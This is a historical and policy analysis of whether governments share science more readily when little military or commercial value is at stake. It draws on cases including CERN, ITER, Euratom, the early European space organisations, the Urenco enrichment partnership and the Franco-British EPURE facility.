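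### The field CERN turned down

In the late 1950s CERN had a chance to move into fusion research, a field with higher stakes. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied fusion in secret, mainly for weapons, and in 1958 they declassified much of their work on controlling it with magnetic fields. CERN's managers were interested because their first large accelerator was nearly finished and they feared losing the engineers. They proposed a joint study with Euratom, the new nuclear energy community of six European countries.

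*Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) uses archival records to trace what happened next. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist on CERN's scientific advisory committee, warned that fusion went beyond basic research and could lead to patent disputes. France and Italy were behind in fusion and wanted to collaborate. Britain was ahead, resisted, and had the proposal reduced to a survey of existing work. One British official admitted privately that others might see this as a "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest". A week after the council agreed to the survey, Britain signed an agreement with the United States that restored their cooperation on nuclear weapons.

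The survey group met three times and did not recommend a joint laboratory. In 1959 members of CERN's leading board, including the director general, suggested that the organisation stay out of fusion, a field with commercial and strategic significance. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, and its first director was John Adams, the CERN engineer who had led the survey.

The fusion case is better evidence than CERN's founding, because the same governments were sharing particle physics at the same time. But fusion differed from particle physics in other ways. Scandinavian delegates feared that fusion would draw money away from accelerators. Britain objected to Euratom itself, which it had not joined. Physicists had learned at a conference in 1958 that a working reactor was much further off than they had hoped. Adams preferred several small experiments to one large machine. Hof accepts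 that money and scientific judgement mattered but puts most weight on Britain's wish to protect its lead.

### Harmless projects that found too few partners

If low stakes were enough for cooperation, CERN should have had little trouble attracting all of Europe, but it did not. Kowarski wrote that the organisers invited every European member of UNESCO to the conference of December 1951 and got no reply from Eastern Europe, while Petitjean reports that they had explicitly excluded Eastern Europe a year earlier. Yugoslavia, which had broken with Stalin, was the only communist country to join during the Cold War. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own institute at Dubna, near Moscow. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* notes that this institute, like CERN, promises that its results will serve only peaceful purposes.

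The two blocs therefore paid for separate laboratories to do the same kind of research, even though it had little military or commercial value. They later cooperated on a smaller scale. In 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment and expertise to the Soviet laboratory at Serpukhov, which was planning the largest accelerator of its kind, and CERN's physicists wanted access to it. Low stakes probably made that exchange possible, but rivalry between the blocs still kept them from running a laboratory together.

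Members can also leave a project at little risk when it has little military or commercial value. Stevenson's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* reported that Britain came close to withdrawing from CERN and ending its support for particle physics in the later 1980s. The government was deciding how to divide an extra £24 million among all the sciences, and particle physics was expensive. Britain stayed, but the decision was mostly about money because no British industry or military programme depended on the results.

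The Superconducting Super Collider is the clearest failure. American physicists made this accelerator their top priority in the early 1980s and expected it to secure the country's lead well into the next century. It would have reached about three times the energy of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The government chose a site in Texas and settled the design before it sought about $2 billion from other countries. Meanwhile, the estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after $2.2 billion had been spent.

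The Office of Technology Assessment called the failure to attract foreign support "a principal factor" in the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider. The office's chapter on the American experience puts more emphasis on doubts about management, performance and rising costs. This second explanation fits the figures better, because even if other governments had paid the full $2 billion, American taxpayers would have had to pay about $9 billion, twice the original estimate for the whole machine. Foreign partners might still have made Congress more reluctant to cancel.

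Other governments had no military or commercial reason to stay out of the Texas project, but they had no strong reason to join it either. They would have helped pay for an American-led machine they had not helped design, on a site they had not chosen. CERN's members, by contrast, agreed on their first machines together, and their council chose Geneva over sites near Paris, in Copenhagen and in Arnhem. European governments also had their own collider to pay for. The Large Hadron Collider's estimated cost in 1995 was $2.3 billion, or $4 billion to $5 billion by American accounting methods. After the Texas project ended, CERN asked the United States for about $400 million towards the Large Hadron Collider, and American scientists were already helping to design and build two of its detectors.

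The International Linear Collider is not open to the possible objection that the Super Collider's organisers asked for partners too late, because physicists planned it as a world project from the start. It would collide electrons with their antiparticles along a straight tunnel at least 20 kilometres long. An international team published a full design in 2013, and Japan emerged as the likely host. But the Japanese government declined to commit in 2019, and in 2022 an expert panel advising it judged that even a preparatory laboratory was premature. Japan wanted to know what other governments would pay, and they wanted a host before they promised money. All of them could wait, because none expected a delay to put them at a commercial or military disadvantage.

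## Did countries share ITER because fusion was far from the market?

In 1959 European governments decided against a joint fusion laboratory, partly because Britain wanted to protect its lead. By 1987 Europe, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing how to design a reactor together. American officials said at the time that sharing was safe because fusion had hardly any commercial uses yet. That was only part of the reason, since the partners also needed each other's money and two leaders wanted a diplomatic success. But some American officials thought the project would help the Soviet military.

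### From secrecy to exchange

Magnetic fusion was declassified in 1958, which made open exchanges possible. The Americans and the Soviets agreed to cooperate that year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Starpower*, a 1987 report to Congress. In 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev strengthened the agreement. The two countries then planned twelve exchanges a year, six in each direction, and American scientists learned most of what they knew about the Soviet programme from them. The United States limited the visits to theory and experiments, excluding regular contact on technology. No visits took place in 1980 and 1981, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

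The United States shared much more with Japan. About 50 people a year travelled in each direction under a 1979 agreement. Japan paid $62 million and the United States $104 million to upgrade a fusion machine in San Diego. The two countries had equal time on the machine and saw all its data. One stated aim of their agreement was to develop commercial fusion power for the 21st century.

Fusion's distance from the market can't explain why the United States shared more with Japan than with the Soviet Union, because it was the same in both cases. Japan was the stronger commercial competitor and the Soviet Union was the military rival, which suggests that Washington worried more about military stakes than commercial ones. But the Soviet Union was short of Western currency, so it could not easily have paid for a share of an American machine.

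### What officials said about the market

In October 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the French president that he was interested in building the next large fusion experiment internationally. A month later he and Ronald Reagan met in Geneva and called for the "widest practicable development" of collaboration on fusion. The United States insisted that its allies take part too. It was already holding talks with Europe and Japan, and in 1986 the three agreed that they needed the same kind of test reactor. The four parties first met to discuss ITER in Vienna in March 1987.

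None of the ITER partners expected to sell fusion electricity soon. The European Community planned to start building a prototype power reactor between 2010 and 2020, and Japan expected to move to fusion around 2040. The United States wanted to know early in the 21st century whether fusion was worth developing, and had no plans for a demonstration plant. All of these dates were well over a decade away. Gorbachev was more hopeful and told the Supreme Soviet in 1986 that scientists thought a "terrestrial sun" was possible before the century ended.

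Countries still had some commercial interests at stake. Europe listed industrial capability among the reasons for its fusion programme. In the United States, some analysts feared that cooperation would help foreign competitors. American industry had little part in fusion research, while Japanese companies were more directly involved and might learn more from a joint reactor.

The US Department of Energy replied that magnetic fusion was in a "pre-competitive stage" and that sharing the technology carried no substantial risk because it had few commercial applications. This is the most direct evidence that a government considered ITER safe to share because fusion was far from the market.

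But the department had a reason to play down the risk, because it needed partners. American fusion budgets had fallen in real terms in nine of the previous ten years. The office estimated that the United States would have to double or triple its annual spending to develop fusion alone, but that a collaborative programme might need an increase of only 20 to 50 percent. Porro's *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told* reports that officials told a congressional hearing in 1987 that going it alone was too expensive and the money was not available. Fusion's distance from the market helped to counter an objection to sharing, but the main American motive was cost.

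### The military objection

In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that technology transfer could be the most serious political obstacle to closer cooperation. Critics worried about the equipment in fusion experiments, such as the powerful beams and microwaves that heat the fuel, because engineers could adapt some of it for military use. Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defence, argued that Soviet agents were already exploiting the openness of Western science. Opponents also expected Soviet scientists to gain more than their hosts from years of working together.

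A working reactor could have military uses too. Fusion produces neutrons, which can turn uranium into fuel for ordinary reactors or make tritium. Nuclear weapons need tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by 5.5 percent a year. The Soviet programme was aiming for a reactor that would breed nuclear fuel. According to the office, though, it would be hard to make much spare tritium in a fusion reactor that also generated electricity.

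Supporters of cooperation accepted that fusion technology had military uses but thought critics were exaggerating them. Magnetic fusion research was not classified, unlike parts of laser fusion. The United States was spending billions of dollars to adapt technologies from its fusion programmes for missile defence, so a country that had only seen the equipment would still have a lot of work to do to adapt it for military use. American scientists had also learned from Soviet scientists how to build a powerful type of microwave generator. Supporters proposed dealing with risky components one at a time. The partners could ask the Soviets to supply the component, restrict who used it, or design the machine without it. Each restriction had a drawback, because a reactor built from older technology might be less useful to everyone.

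Belfield's view that ITER lacks significant dual-use implications would therefore have been controversial in 1987. American agencies disagreed about how serious the danger was, and the office did not expect the United States to join a major project with the Soviet Union until that disagreement was settled, probably by the president.

The American proposal postponed the problem by starting with a joint design. The four parties would spend three years and $150 million to $200 million on it, without developing technology together, and could then build the reactor jointly, build it alone or withdraw. Fusion's military stakes had not changed, but a government risked much less by agreeing only to a design.

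The Soviet Union had broken up before anyone had to decide whether to build ITER. Russia took its place, and by 1995 engineers were working on the design in the United States, Japan and Germany. Washington probably had less reason to fear what Moscow would do with the equipment, though it was no less useful to armies than before. This fits Powell's argument that a partner's gains matter when it could use them in a war that either side considers a real option.

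### The fight over the site

Europe had already found it hard to agree on a site for a fusion machine. Members of the European Community argued for two and a half years over where to put the Joint European Torus, and the dispute nearly ended the project. The machine was built next to Britain's Culham laboratory, and Britain paid 10 percent of the costs as a premium for hosting, in addition to its ordinary contribution.

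The office expected a harder fight over ITER. It thought neither superpower would accept a site in the other's territory, and that Europe and Japan might each refuse to join unless they could host the reactor. Europe and Japan did compete to host it, at Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. Ministers meeting in Moscow chose Cadarache in June 2005, and Japan's compensation included European money for research facilities in Japan. The host also has to supply the land, roads and power connections at its own expense.

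Governments competed to host ITER for the prestige, jobs and construction contracts, which a host receives whether or not fusion ever makes money. Owning fusion technology had little to do with the dispute, because every member would have access to the results wherever the reactor stood. The low stakes in the results therefore did not make it easy to agree on a site, although they may have made it easier to compensate the losing bidder.

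### How members build the reactor

The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006. The text appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Important decisions, including changes to the budget and to each member's share, must be unanimous. On most other matters the members seek consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that depend on their contributions. This suits a large country better than CERN's equal votes.

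Members contribute some cash and staff as well as components. They began with one complete design and divided the components between them. Each component has an agreed value that counts towards its maker's share, and if it costs more than that, the member that builds it pays the difference. Each member has a domestic agency that hires companies to make its components and send them to France, where the ITER Organization checks and assembles them.

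The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which the fusion takes place, is made in nine sectors, for example. Europe's agency completed the last of Europe's sectors in 2026 with the companies Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). A government that pays by supplying parts can spend much of the money at home, and its companies learn to make parts that a fusion industry would need.

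The partners also had practical reasons to contribute components instead of cash. In 1987 their budget cycles and currencies differed, and the Soviet Union had little money the others could use. But the office doubted that the partners could keep each component's technology private, because they wanted to learn the techniques. ITER is not a partitioned project, because its members divided the manufacturing but kept a common design and rules for sharing inventions.

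Splitting the work makes the whole project more expensive. The best early estimate came from a survey of technical staff who had worked on INTOR, an earlier international design study for a reactor. They thought building the reactor jointly would add about 70 percent to the total cost, 15 percent to the staff and two years to the schedule. The office warned that these figures might not apply elsewhere and that the Joint European Torus had probably not cost that much extra.

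Sharing could still save each member a lot of money. Even with 70 percent added to the total, four equal partners would each pay about 43 percent of the cost of building the reactor alone, and seven would each pay about 24 percent. These figures leave out the cost of delays. When several countries make parts of the same vessel, one late part can hold up everyone, and the organisation cannot simply switch suppliers.

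### Who may use what the members learn

The ITER agreement has an annex on intellectual property, which covers patents, designs and confidential know-how. A member or company that invents something while working on the project owns the invention and can patent it in any country, but must share it with the other members on terms that depend on how they want to use it. The sharing rules are weaker for knowledge that a company already had and built into its component.

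| What another member wants it for | Invention made for ITER | Older patent built into a component | Older trade secret built into a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded fusion research | Free, permanent licence | Free, permanent licence if ITER needs the technology | Owner must try to license it, or to supply the item, for payment |
| Commercial fusion | Licence on terms no worse than anyone else gets | Owner must try to license it, or to supply the component on reasonable terms | Owner must try to license it, or to supply the component on reasonable terms |
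| Other industries | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The duty to share is strongest for research and weakest for knowledge that companies can already sell. Governments promised each other commercial licences for future inventions in an industry that did not yet exist, but they made no equally firm promise for trade secrets that were already worth money. The same governments, in the same document, gave away less when the commercial stake was higher, which supports the modest reading of the objection.

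ITER's publication rules are similarly cautious, unlike CERN's early policy on patents. ITER must publish its scientific results, but only after allowing a reasonable time to obtain patents and other protection.

Licences also don't convey the expertise that comes from making a component. The office pointed out in 1987 that data is fairly easy to share, while expertise is much harder to pass on. A Japanese company with a licence for a European component has the right to make it but lacks the European company's experience of making one.

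Members dealt with military uses separately. They may use ITER's technology only for peaceful purposes, but they remain free to use anything they developed independently. They also don't have to transfer material, equipment or technology if that would break their own export-control laws. A government can therefore withhold a sensitive item without leaving the project or breaking the agreement.

### Delays, costs and Russia

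ITER is a poor example of low stakes making cooperation easy. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment listed a completion date of 2005 and a construction cost of $8 billion to $10 billion. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion (Feore 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). The two estimates may not cover the same costs, but even if inflation doubled the 1995 figure for the whole reactor, Europe's share would be higher.

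Workers are still assembling ITER. They installed the seventh of its nine main modules in late November 2026, and the last two are due by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that the sixth module was in place almost six months ahead of the current schedule.

It is hard to know how much of the delay comes from cooperation. Nobody had built a reactor like this before, and a single country might have been late too. Low stakes may have contributed, since no member was losing customers or falling behind militarily while it waited. Low stakes also make a project easier to cut. European and Japanese officials told the office in the 1990s that they doubted the United States would keep funding international projects.

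Russia's membership shows how the ITER Agreement holds the project together. Russia still has a role in ITER despite European Union sanctions over its war in Ukraine, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) described. CERN's council, by contrast, suspended Russia's observer status. Low stakes probably don't explain the difference, because they were low at CERN too. A more likely reason is that ITER needs what its members build. The agreement also has no procedure for expelling a member. Any member except the host can leave once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost.

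### Sharing since the market came closer

Fusion is no longer as far from the market as it was in 1987, at least in the plans of companies and governments. In 2023 the American company Helion announced the first agreement to sell fusion power, to Microsoft (cited in Desai, Hua and Roma, 2025, *Building a path toward global deployment of fusion*). The US Department of Energy's latest plan aims for commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. releases roadmap for fusion science, technology*). The European Commission wants rules and finance in place by 2034 so that companies can build the first commercial plants. China's goal is 2050. These dates may slip, as fusion dates usually have.

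If low stakes helped governments to share fusion, rising stakes should now lead them to put more into national programmes and share less. The first change is well under way. The American plan is meant to strengthen national leadership in a global race, and Feore describes the European strategy as a bet that decades of public research can become an industrial advantage. *Fusion Commission Fall 2025 Report Draft* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, went further, calling American leadership in fusion "a geopolitical necessity" and naming China as the main competitor.

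The evidence that members are sharing less is much weaker. Xinhua's account of the American plan mentions no limit on what the country's laboratories can share with ITER, and China has publicly moved toward more cooperation. In September 2026 its state-owned fusion company hosted an event that opened with the signing of a cooperation agreement with ITER, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). Global Times' *China invites global partners to deepen fusion engineering cooperation toward practical applications* (2026) reported that the company's parent, CNNC, invited other countries to join a new platform for fusion engineering.

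An invitation in Chinese state media is easy to make, however, before partners discuss what they will hand over. The National Academies noted that in an earlier period of fusion cooperation, the general incentives were strong but some reluctance appeared once discussion turned to specific projects. ITER now has a "Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project", which suggests that the organisation is trying to work with companies rather than shut them out.

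New partnerships may be a better guide than ITER to what governments are willing to share today. World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026) reports that British and American organisations announced several agreements in September 2026 to speed up commercial fusion, including one between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. At a Chinese event, a Chinese institute signed an agreement with one in Thailand. Neither of these agreements joins the United States and China. This fits the idea that governments choose friendlier partners as the market approaches, but two agreements are weak evidence, and the United States was already sharing more with Japan than with the Soviet Union when the market was decades away.

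ITER would probably look much the same even if its members had become more protective, because they fixed its rules in 2006 and the free research licences last even if a member leaves. A government could use its export-control laws to hold something back, and outsiders might never learn of it. The members have kept promises they made when fusion was far from the market, but we cannot tell from this whether they would make them again. Europe, the United States and China have separate plans for the commercial plants that would follow ITER, and the 2006 agreement does not oblige them to build those plants together.

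## Do the same partners cooperate less when more is at stake?

ITER alone cannot show what its members would have done with more at stake. A fairer test is to compare lower-stakes and higher-stakes projects that the same governments ran in the same years. Western Europe has several such pairs, because its governments repeatedly tried to share nuclear and space technology from the 1950s on. They usually shared the more valuable technology less fully, but the paired projects also differed in cost, difficulty and management. Some allies have also shared uranium enrichment, and even a facility for checking nuclear warheads, although the military stakes there are about as high as they can be.

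### Euratom's reactors and its fusion research

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) began work in January 1958. Its members were Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, all of which except Luxembourg also belonged to CERN. Euratom's founders wanted to create a European nuclear industry and expected this to be easier than integrating coal and steel, because nuclear power had no established firms with interests to defend. *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (Guzzetti, 1995) describes how that hope soon failed as governments pressed ahead with their own nuclear programmes.

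Military interests caused trouble for Euratom from the start. An early plan included a joint plant to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Many power stations need slightly enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium, so the same technology can serve both. The six governments dropped the plan when they set up Euratom, partly because the United States was willing to supply all they might need. France then built its own plant at Pierrelatte, which opened in 1967 and produced uranium almost entirely for the military.

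By 1961 France was also obstructing the inspections of its nuclear sites that the Euratom treaty required. Étienne Hirsch, the Frenchman who led Euratom's commission, raised this with President Charles de Gaulle. By Hirsch's account, de Gaulle answered that France was now making nuclear weapons and would not give anyone information about its defence. Hirsch did not get a second term, and from then on every important decision in Euratom's council had to be unanimous.

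The members also disagreed about which reactors to develop. Italy and the smaller members wanted American designs, which ran on enriched uranium, because they were the cheapest available. France preferred a design that ran on natural uranium, mainly because it did not depend on American fuel. France and West Germany were building up industries of their own, and the other members wondered what they were paying for and demanded a fair return in contracts or laboratories on their own territory. According to CVCE, this is why Euratom's research centre was divided between Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany. Euratom's commission asked for an extra 50 million units of account, the common accounting currency, on top of a five-year budget of 425 million, and in 1965 the members gave it 5.5 million.

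Euratom had put much of its own effort into Orgel, a reactor design that the member states were not developing themselves. France blocked an agreement with the United States on the project because it did not want to give away a European lead in the technology. Euratom presented Orgel to industry in October 1965, years after companies had made their main investment decisions. In 1967, only one consortium answered the call to design a prototype, and it had already built Orgel's experimental reactor. The Community abandoned the project in 1969.

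But oil was cheap in the 1960s, and nuclear power would have struggled even if the members had agreed about everything. Euratom's advisers had expected 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1967, but the six member countries had 2.2 million in 1968.

Cooperation on fusion went better. Guzzetti calls it the only field in which Euratom effectively coordinated all the members' main research centres from the beginning. One reason, according to Curli (2022) in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, is that nobody expected fusion to raise the questions about industrial use that fission did. Between 1959 and 1962 Euratom signed five contracts with national fusion laboratories, paying between a third and three-quarters of their costs and sending its own staff to work there. The six countries' share of the world's fusion research grew from 7.5 percent in 1959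 to about 20 percent in 1968.

Members were still wary. Werner Heisenberg and other German physicists worried about French dominance and about the military research France was doing at one of its centres. They rejected Euratom's proposed contract in July 1960 and signed in January 1961, after it became clear that Euratom would support their institute near Munich without internationalising it. They limited Euratom's share of the costs to a third. Italy later complained that its share of the fusion money was smaller than its share of contributions to Euratom as a whole. The same worries about secrecy and fair return damaged the reactor programme, but in fusion the members could settle them.

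The comparison supports the idea that low stakes make cooperation easier, with some reservations. Euratom had contracts with national laboratories for both fusion and reactor work, so the form of the contracts does not explain why fusion did better. But fusion received only 31 million units of account in the five-year programme that began in 1963, about 7 percent of the total, according to CORDIS's *Second research and training programme (Euratom)*. Reactors took about half of the research money in the first two programmes, so members had much more to argue about there. Curli adds that governments protected fusion partly because they wanted part of Euratom to survive.

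### Science satellites and rockets

In the early 1960s Western European governments set up the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) to build satellites for science and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a rocket to launch satellites. ELDO's rocket, Europa, used the British missile Blue Streak as its first stage. Krige traces the missile's conversion from a weapon to a civilian launcher in *The Launch of ELDO*.

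Some countries joined ESRO but not ELDO. Badenoch, in *ESRO and ELDO*, lists eight countries that stayed out of ELDO. They included Sweden and Switzerland, which joined ESRO but were neutral and worried that a rocket was too much like a missile. Others stayed out because of the cost, so military stakes explain only some of the absences.

Britain built the first stage of the rocket, France the second and West Germany the third. Galactic Journey reports that two test flights failed because of the French stage. The eighth of ELDO's eleven launches was the first with all three stages working, so only the last four could have reached orbit, and all four failed. In the last, on 5 November 1971, the rocket exploded about 150 seconds after launch from French Guiana, according to Space Odyssey Hub's *ESA Deep Dive Part 1*.

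The members also quarrelled about money. Britain threatened to withdraw in the mid-1960s and won concessions (Krige and Russo 2000, *A History of the European Space Agency*). The European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced both organisations in 1975, later described ELDO's record in the 1960s as "one of technological failure, cost overruns and political dispute" (quoted by SpaceNews).

Cooperation on science went better than cooperation on rockets, but it was not smooth. ESRO had crises too, even though its satellites had little military or commercial value. It gave up its most ambitious project, a large astronomical satellite, as costs rose and budgets shrank. It launched seven satellites, about half as many as it had planned.

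ELDO had a much harder job than ESRO, which launched its satellites on American rockets instead of developing its own. ELDO also had no single manager with authority over the whole rocket, and a three-stage rocket is hard to divide among separate builders because each stage depends on the one below. The high stakes may have caused this weakness, since a government that expects rocketry to be valuable wants its own industry to build an entire stage. It is hard to say how much of ELDO's failure to blame on this and how much on inexperience.

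Ariane, the rocket that followed Europa, suggests that management mattered more than the stakes. Many of the same governments funded it, and its commercial value was at least as great as Europa's, but France led the project and paid most of the cost. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979.

ESA's *A history of the European Space Agency* explains that, under the agreements that led to Ariane, every member had to contribute to the science programme, while applications programmes were optional. Governments could therefore cooperate on a launcher without making every member pay for it. This fits the modest reading of the objection, that higher stakes bring fewer partners and tighter terms.

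### Two kinds of fusion

Governments have also shared some nuclear research while holding back other work. At the 1958 conference in Geneva where the three fusion powers ended their secrecy, the Italian official Felice Ippolito noticed that the Soviet delegates were open about fusion but very guarded about every other nuclear subject. He thought this was probably because industrial uses of fusion were still so far away.

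But governments were open only about magnetic fusion, the method that ITER uses. In inertial fusion, lasers compress a pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart, a process that shares much of its physics with a hydrogen bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *WNP-35 Classification Bulletin Lasers and Thermonuclear Burn* (1970) left research on confining hot gas with electromagnetic fields unclassified but classified research on using lasers to implode fuel to high densities. So in the 1970s the United States exchanged magnetic fusion scientists with the Soviet Union while keeping much of its laser work secret from its own allies.

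This secrecy lasted until December 1993, when the US Department of Energy declassified parts of the laser programme. Physics Today's *Veil of secrecy is lifted from parts of Livermore's laser fusion program* (1994) attributes the secrecy to the programme's possible relevance to nuclear weapons and its possible value as a commercial source of energy. The department justified the change partly by pointing out that researchers abroad were already publishing similar work, which made the secrets less valuable. After the Cold War, it was also disclosing much else about its nuclear past, including secret weapons tests.

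The two kinds of fusion are the closest match of the three pairs. Both aimed at the same source of energy, neither was close to producing it, and the same government decided how to treat them. Physicists found both extremely hard, so engineering difficulty does not explain why the United States shared one and not the other.

Money may explain part of it, though. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the early 1990s and needed other ways to check that its warheads still worked. The National Academies describe inertial fusion and its main machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, as part of the programme for doing so. A project with a military purpose has a military budget and less need for foreign money. France built its own giant laser near Bordeaux for the same purpose. Secrecy had eased by then, but neither country made its laser a joint project.

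### Sharing uranium enrichment

Governments sometimes share technology even when the military stakes are high. On 4 March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop and use gas centrifuges together. These machines spin uranium gas at great speed to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. The treaty came into force on 19 July 1971, according to the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971). Urenco, the company the three countries set up, has sold enriched uranium ever since.

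Thirteen years earlier the six members of Euratom, including West Germany and the Netherlands, had decided against enriching uranium together. The technology's military value had not fallen in the meantime, and its commercial value had probably risen because countries were building more power stations. But the method had changed, since German, British and Dutch engineers had all made progress with centrifuges, and the new group of countries was smaller and did not include France. The three partners also all wanted to avoid depending on the United States for fuel.

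France led a separate venture, Eurodif, founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. It used an older method, gaseous diffusion, which France had already developed at Pierrelatte for its military. Governments had even shared the reprocessing of used reactor fuel, which recovers plutonium that can be used in bombs. All of Euratom's members and several other countries joined a company that finished a small reprocessing plant in Belgium in 1966. These projects all went ahead despite the high military stakes, but most of the countries involved were allies.

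The Almelo treaty addresses the military risk with rules on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, inspections and protecting information, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). These rules did not stop the most damaging leak of nuclear technology since the 1940s.

In May 1972 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took a job in Amsterdam with FDO, a consulting firm. According to an extract from David Albright's *Peddling Peril*, FDO belonged to a contractor for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Khan's work let him see centrifuge technology that Pakistan had no other way to get. A secret report by Dutch officials found that he had been in a position to copy an advanced centrifuge design, the 4M, between 1972 and 1975. The Dutch broadcaster VPRO revealed the finding in January 2005, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear power.

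The Dutch government published a much more cautious version. It found no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them to another country, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained the technology through him, as the archive reports in *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. Khan went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme. In February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993.

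Urenco is therefore evidence both that allies can share dangerous technology and that sharing it is risky. Khan worked for a supplier to one of the partners and did not steal from Urenco itself, so a single careless firm could expose the partners' secrets. However, a purely Dutch programme might have used the same contractor and suffered the same theft.

The partners became more careful about how they shared the technology, but still sold it. In a 2005 treaty (Tractatenblad 2005), they allowed the French company Areva to use Urenco's process for purposes other than making weapons. A joint venture between the two companies develops and manufactures the centrifuges and supplies them as sealed units, so the French plant's operators can run them without learning how to make them. France already had nuclear weapons, so the arrangement protects Urenco's commercial lead as well as its military secrets.

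The sealed centrifuges show how a partner can benefit from a technology without access to the knowledge behind it. This works for enrichment because the user can measure the product, uranium, and because the machines run for years with little attention from their designers. Sharing the technology this way would be much harder if partners had to understand it to use it well.

### A shared weapons laboratory

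In an even more sensitive collaboration, Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 2010 to build and run a joint facility, EPURE, at Valduc in eastern France, where each country can test parts of its nuclear warheads. Scientists there set off ordinary explosives around a dummy warhead and X-ray it as it implodes. The tests cause no nuclear explosion, so they comply with the treaty banning such explosions. The text published by the UK government lists the purposes as keeping weapons safe and secure, certifying that the stockpile works, and countering nuclear terrorism.

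Britain and France share the building and the equipment, but each runs its own experiments, so neither has to show the other how its warheads work. British and French engineers developed one of the X-ray machines at Aldermaston, Britain's nuclear weapons centre, before moving it to France, according to *The UK/French joint technological developments* from the French atomic energy commission (CEA). French teams did the first experiment in October 2014 and had done more than ten by the programme's tenth anniversary. The CEA reports that the buildings Britain was responsible for opened in 2019.

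In a reader's comment on Arms Control Wonk's *More on EPURE*, John Ainslie noted that American laboratories had borrowed British facilities for experiments of this kind, so Britain may already have had procedures for hosting a foreign laboratory's experiments without seeing the data.

Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, called the main motive for the joint facility "extremely simple: to save money" in Physics Today's *France and UK to build joint nuclear testing facility* (2010). This supports the view that governments will cooperate even on weapons research if the equipment is expensive enough and they can keep their results to themselves. But Britain and France had both had nuclear weapons for decades, so neither was giving the other a new capability. They are also close allies and did not expect to fight each other.

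### Difficulty, money and numbers

In the first three comparisons, governments shared less when more was at stake, but the projects differed in other ways too.

| Higher and lower stakes | Difficulty | Money | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom's reactors and its fusion research | Fusion was harder, but nobody expected a working machine soon | Reactors took about half of the research budget, fusion about 7 percent of the second programme | The same six |
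| ELDO and ESRO | A new rocket was harder to build than small satellites | Both overran their budgets or cut their plans | Seven in ELDO, ten in ESRO |
| Laser and magnetic fusion | Both unsolved | Military budgets paid for lasers in the United States | National laser programmes, international magnetic ones |

The difficulty of the work is a serious rival explanation only for the rockets. The number of members explains very little. ESRO did better than ELDO despite having more members, and CERN had twice as many members as Euratom. Having few members does seem to help when the stakes are high, since three countries founded Urenco and two share Valduc. The reprocessing plant in Belgium is an exception, with many members and no partition between them, though it was small.

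The strongest rival explanation for cooperation is cost. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the costs and participants of selected large science projects, most of them American, that existed or were planned in 1995. The list has 19 projects, not counting separate components of the space station. Eight had an estimated cost of more than $1.5 billion, and all of those except the Superconducting Super Collider had foreign partners. Of the 11 that cost about $1 billion or less, only two had any. Most of the 19 had little military or commercial value, so low stakes cannot explain why only some were international. Cost explains the difference much better.

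The list also counts slightly against the objection about stakes. All six of its space projects had foreign partners, although the United States considered space technology worth protecting. Only one of its nine projects in particle and nuclear physics had any. Cost explains some of the difference. But the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, a space telescope that the United States shared with Germany, cost $957 million, and several of the physics machines that one country built alone cost about the same.

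The office left defence research and most questions about commercial value out of its list, so the list cannot show how governments treat a technology that is both expensive and dangerous to share. The best evidence on that is laser fusion, where the United States kept the work to itself.

### What a hand-picked set can show

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous and people know how they ended. A writer could accurately illustrate failed cooperation on nuclear power and rockets with Orgel and ELDO, or successful cooperation with Ariane and Dragon, the experimental reactor in Britain to which Euratom contributed 43 percent of the budget. Even the failures are open to dispute. Guzzetti thinks historians have judged Euratom's research too harshly because its industrial plans collapsed.

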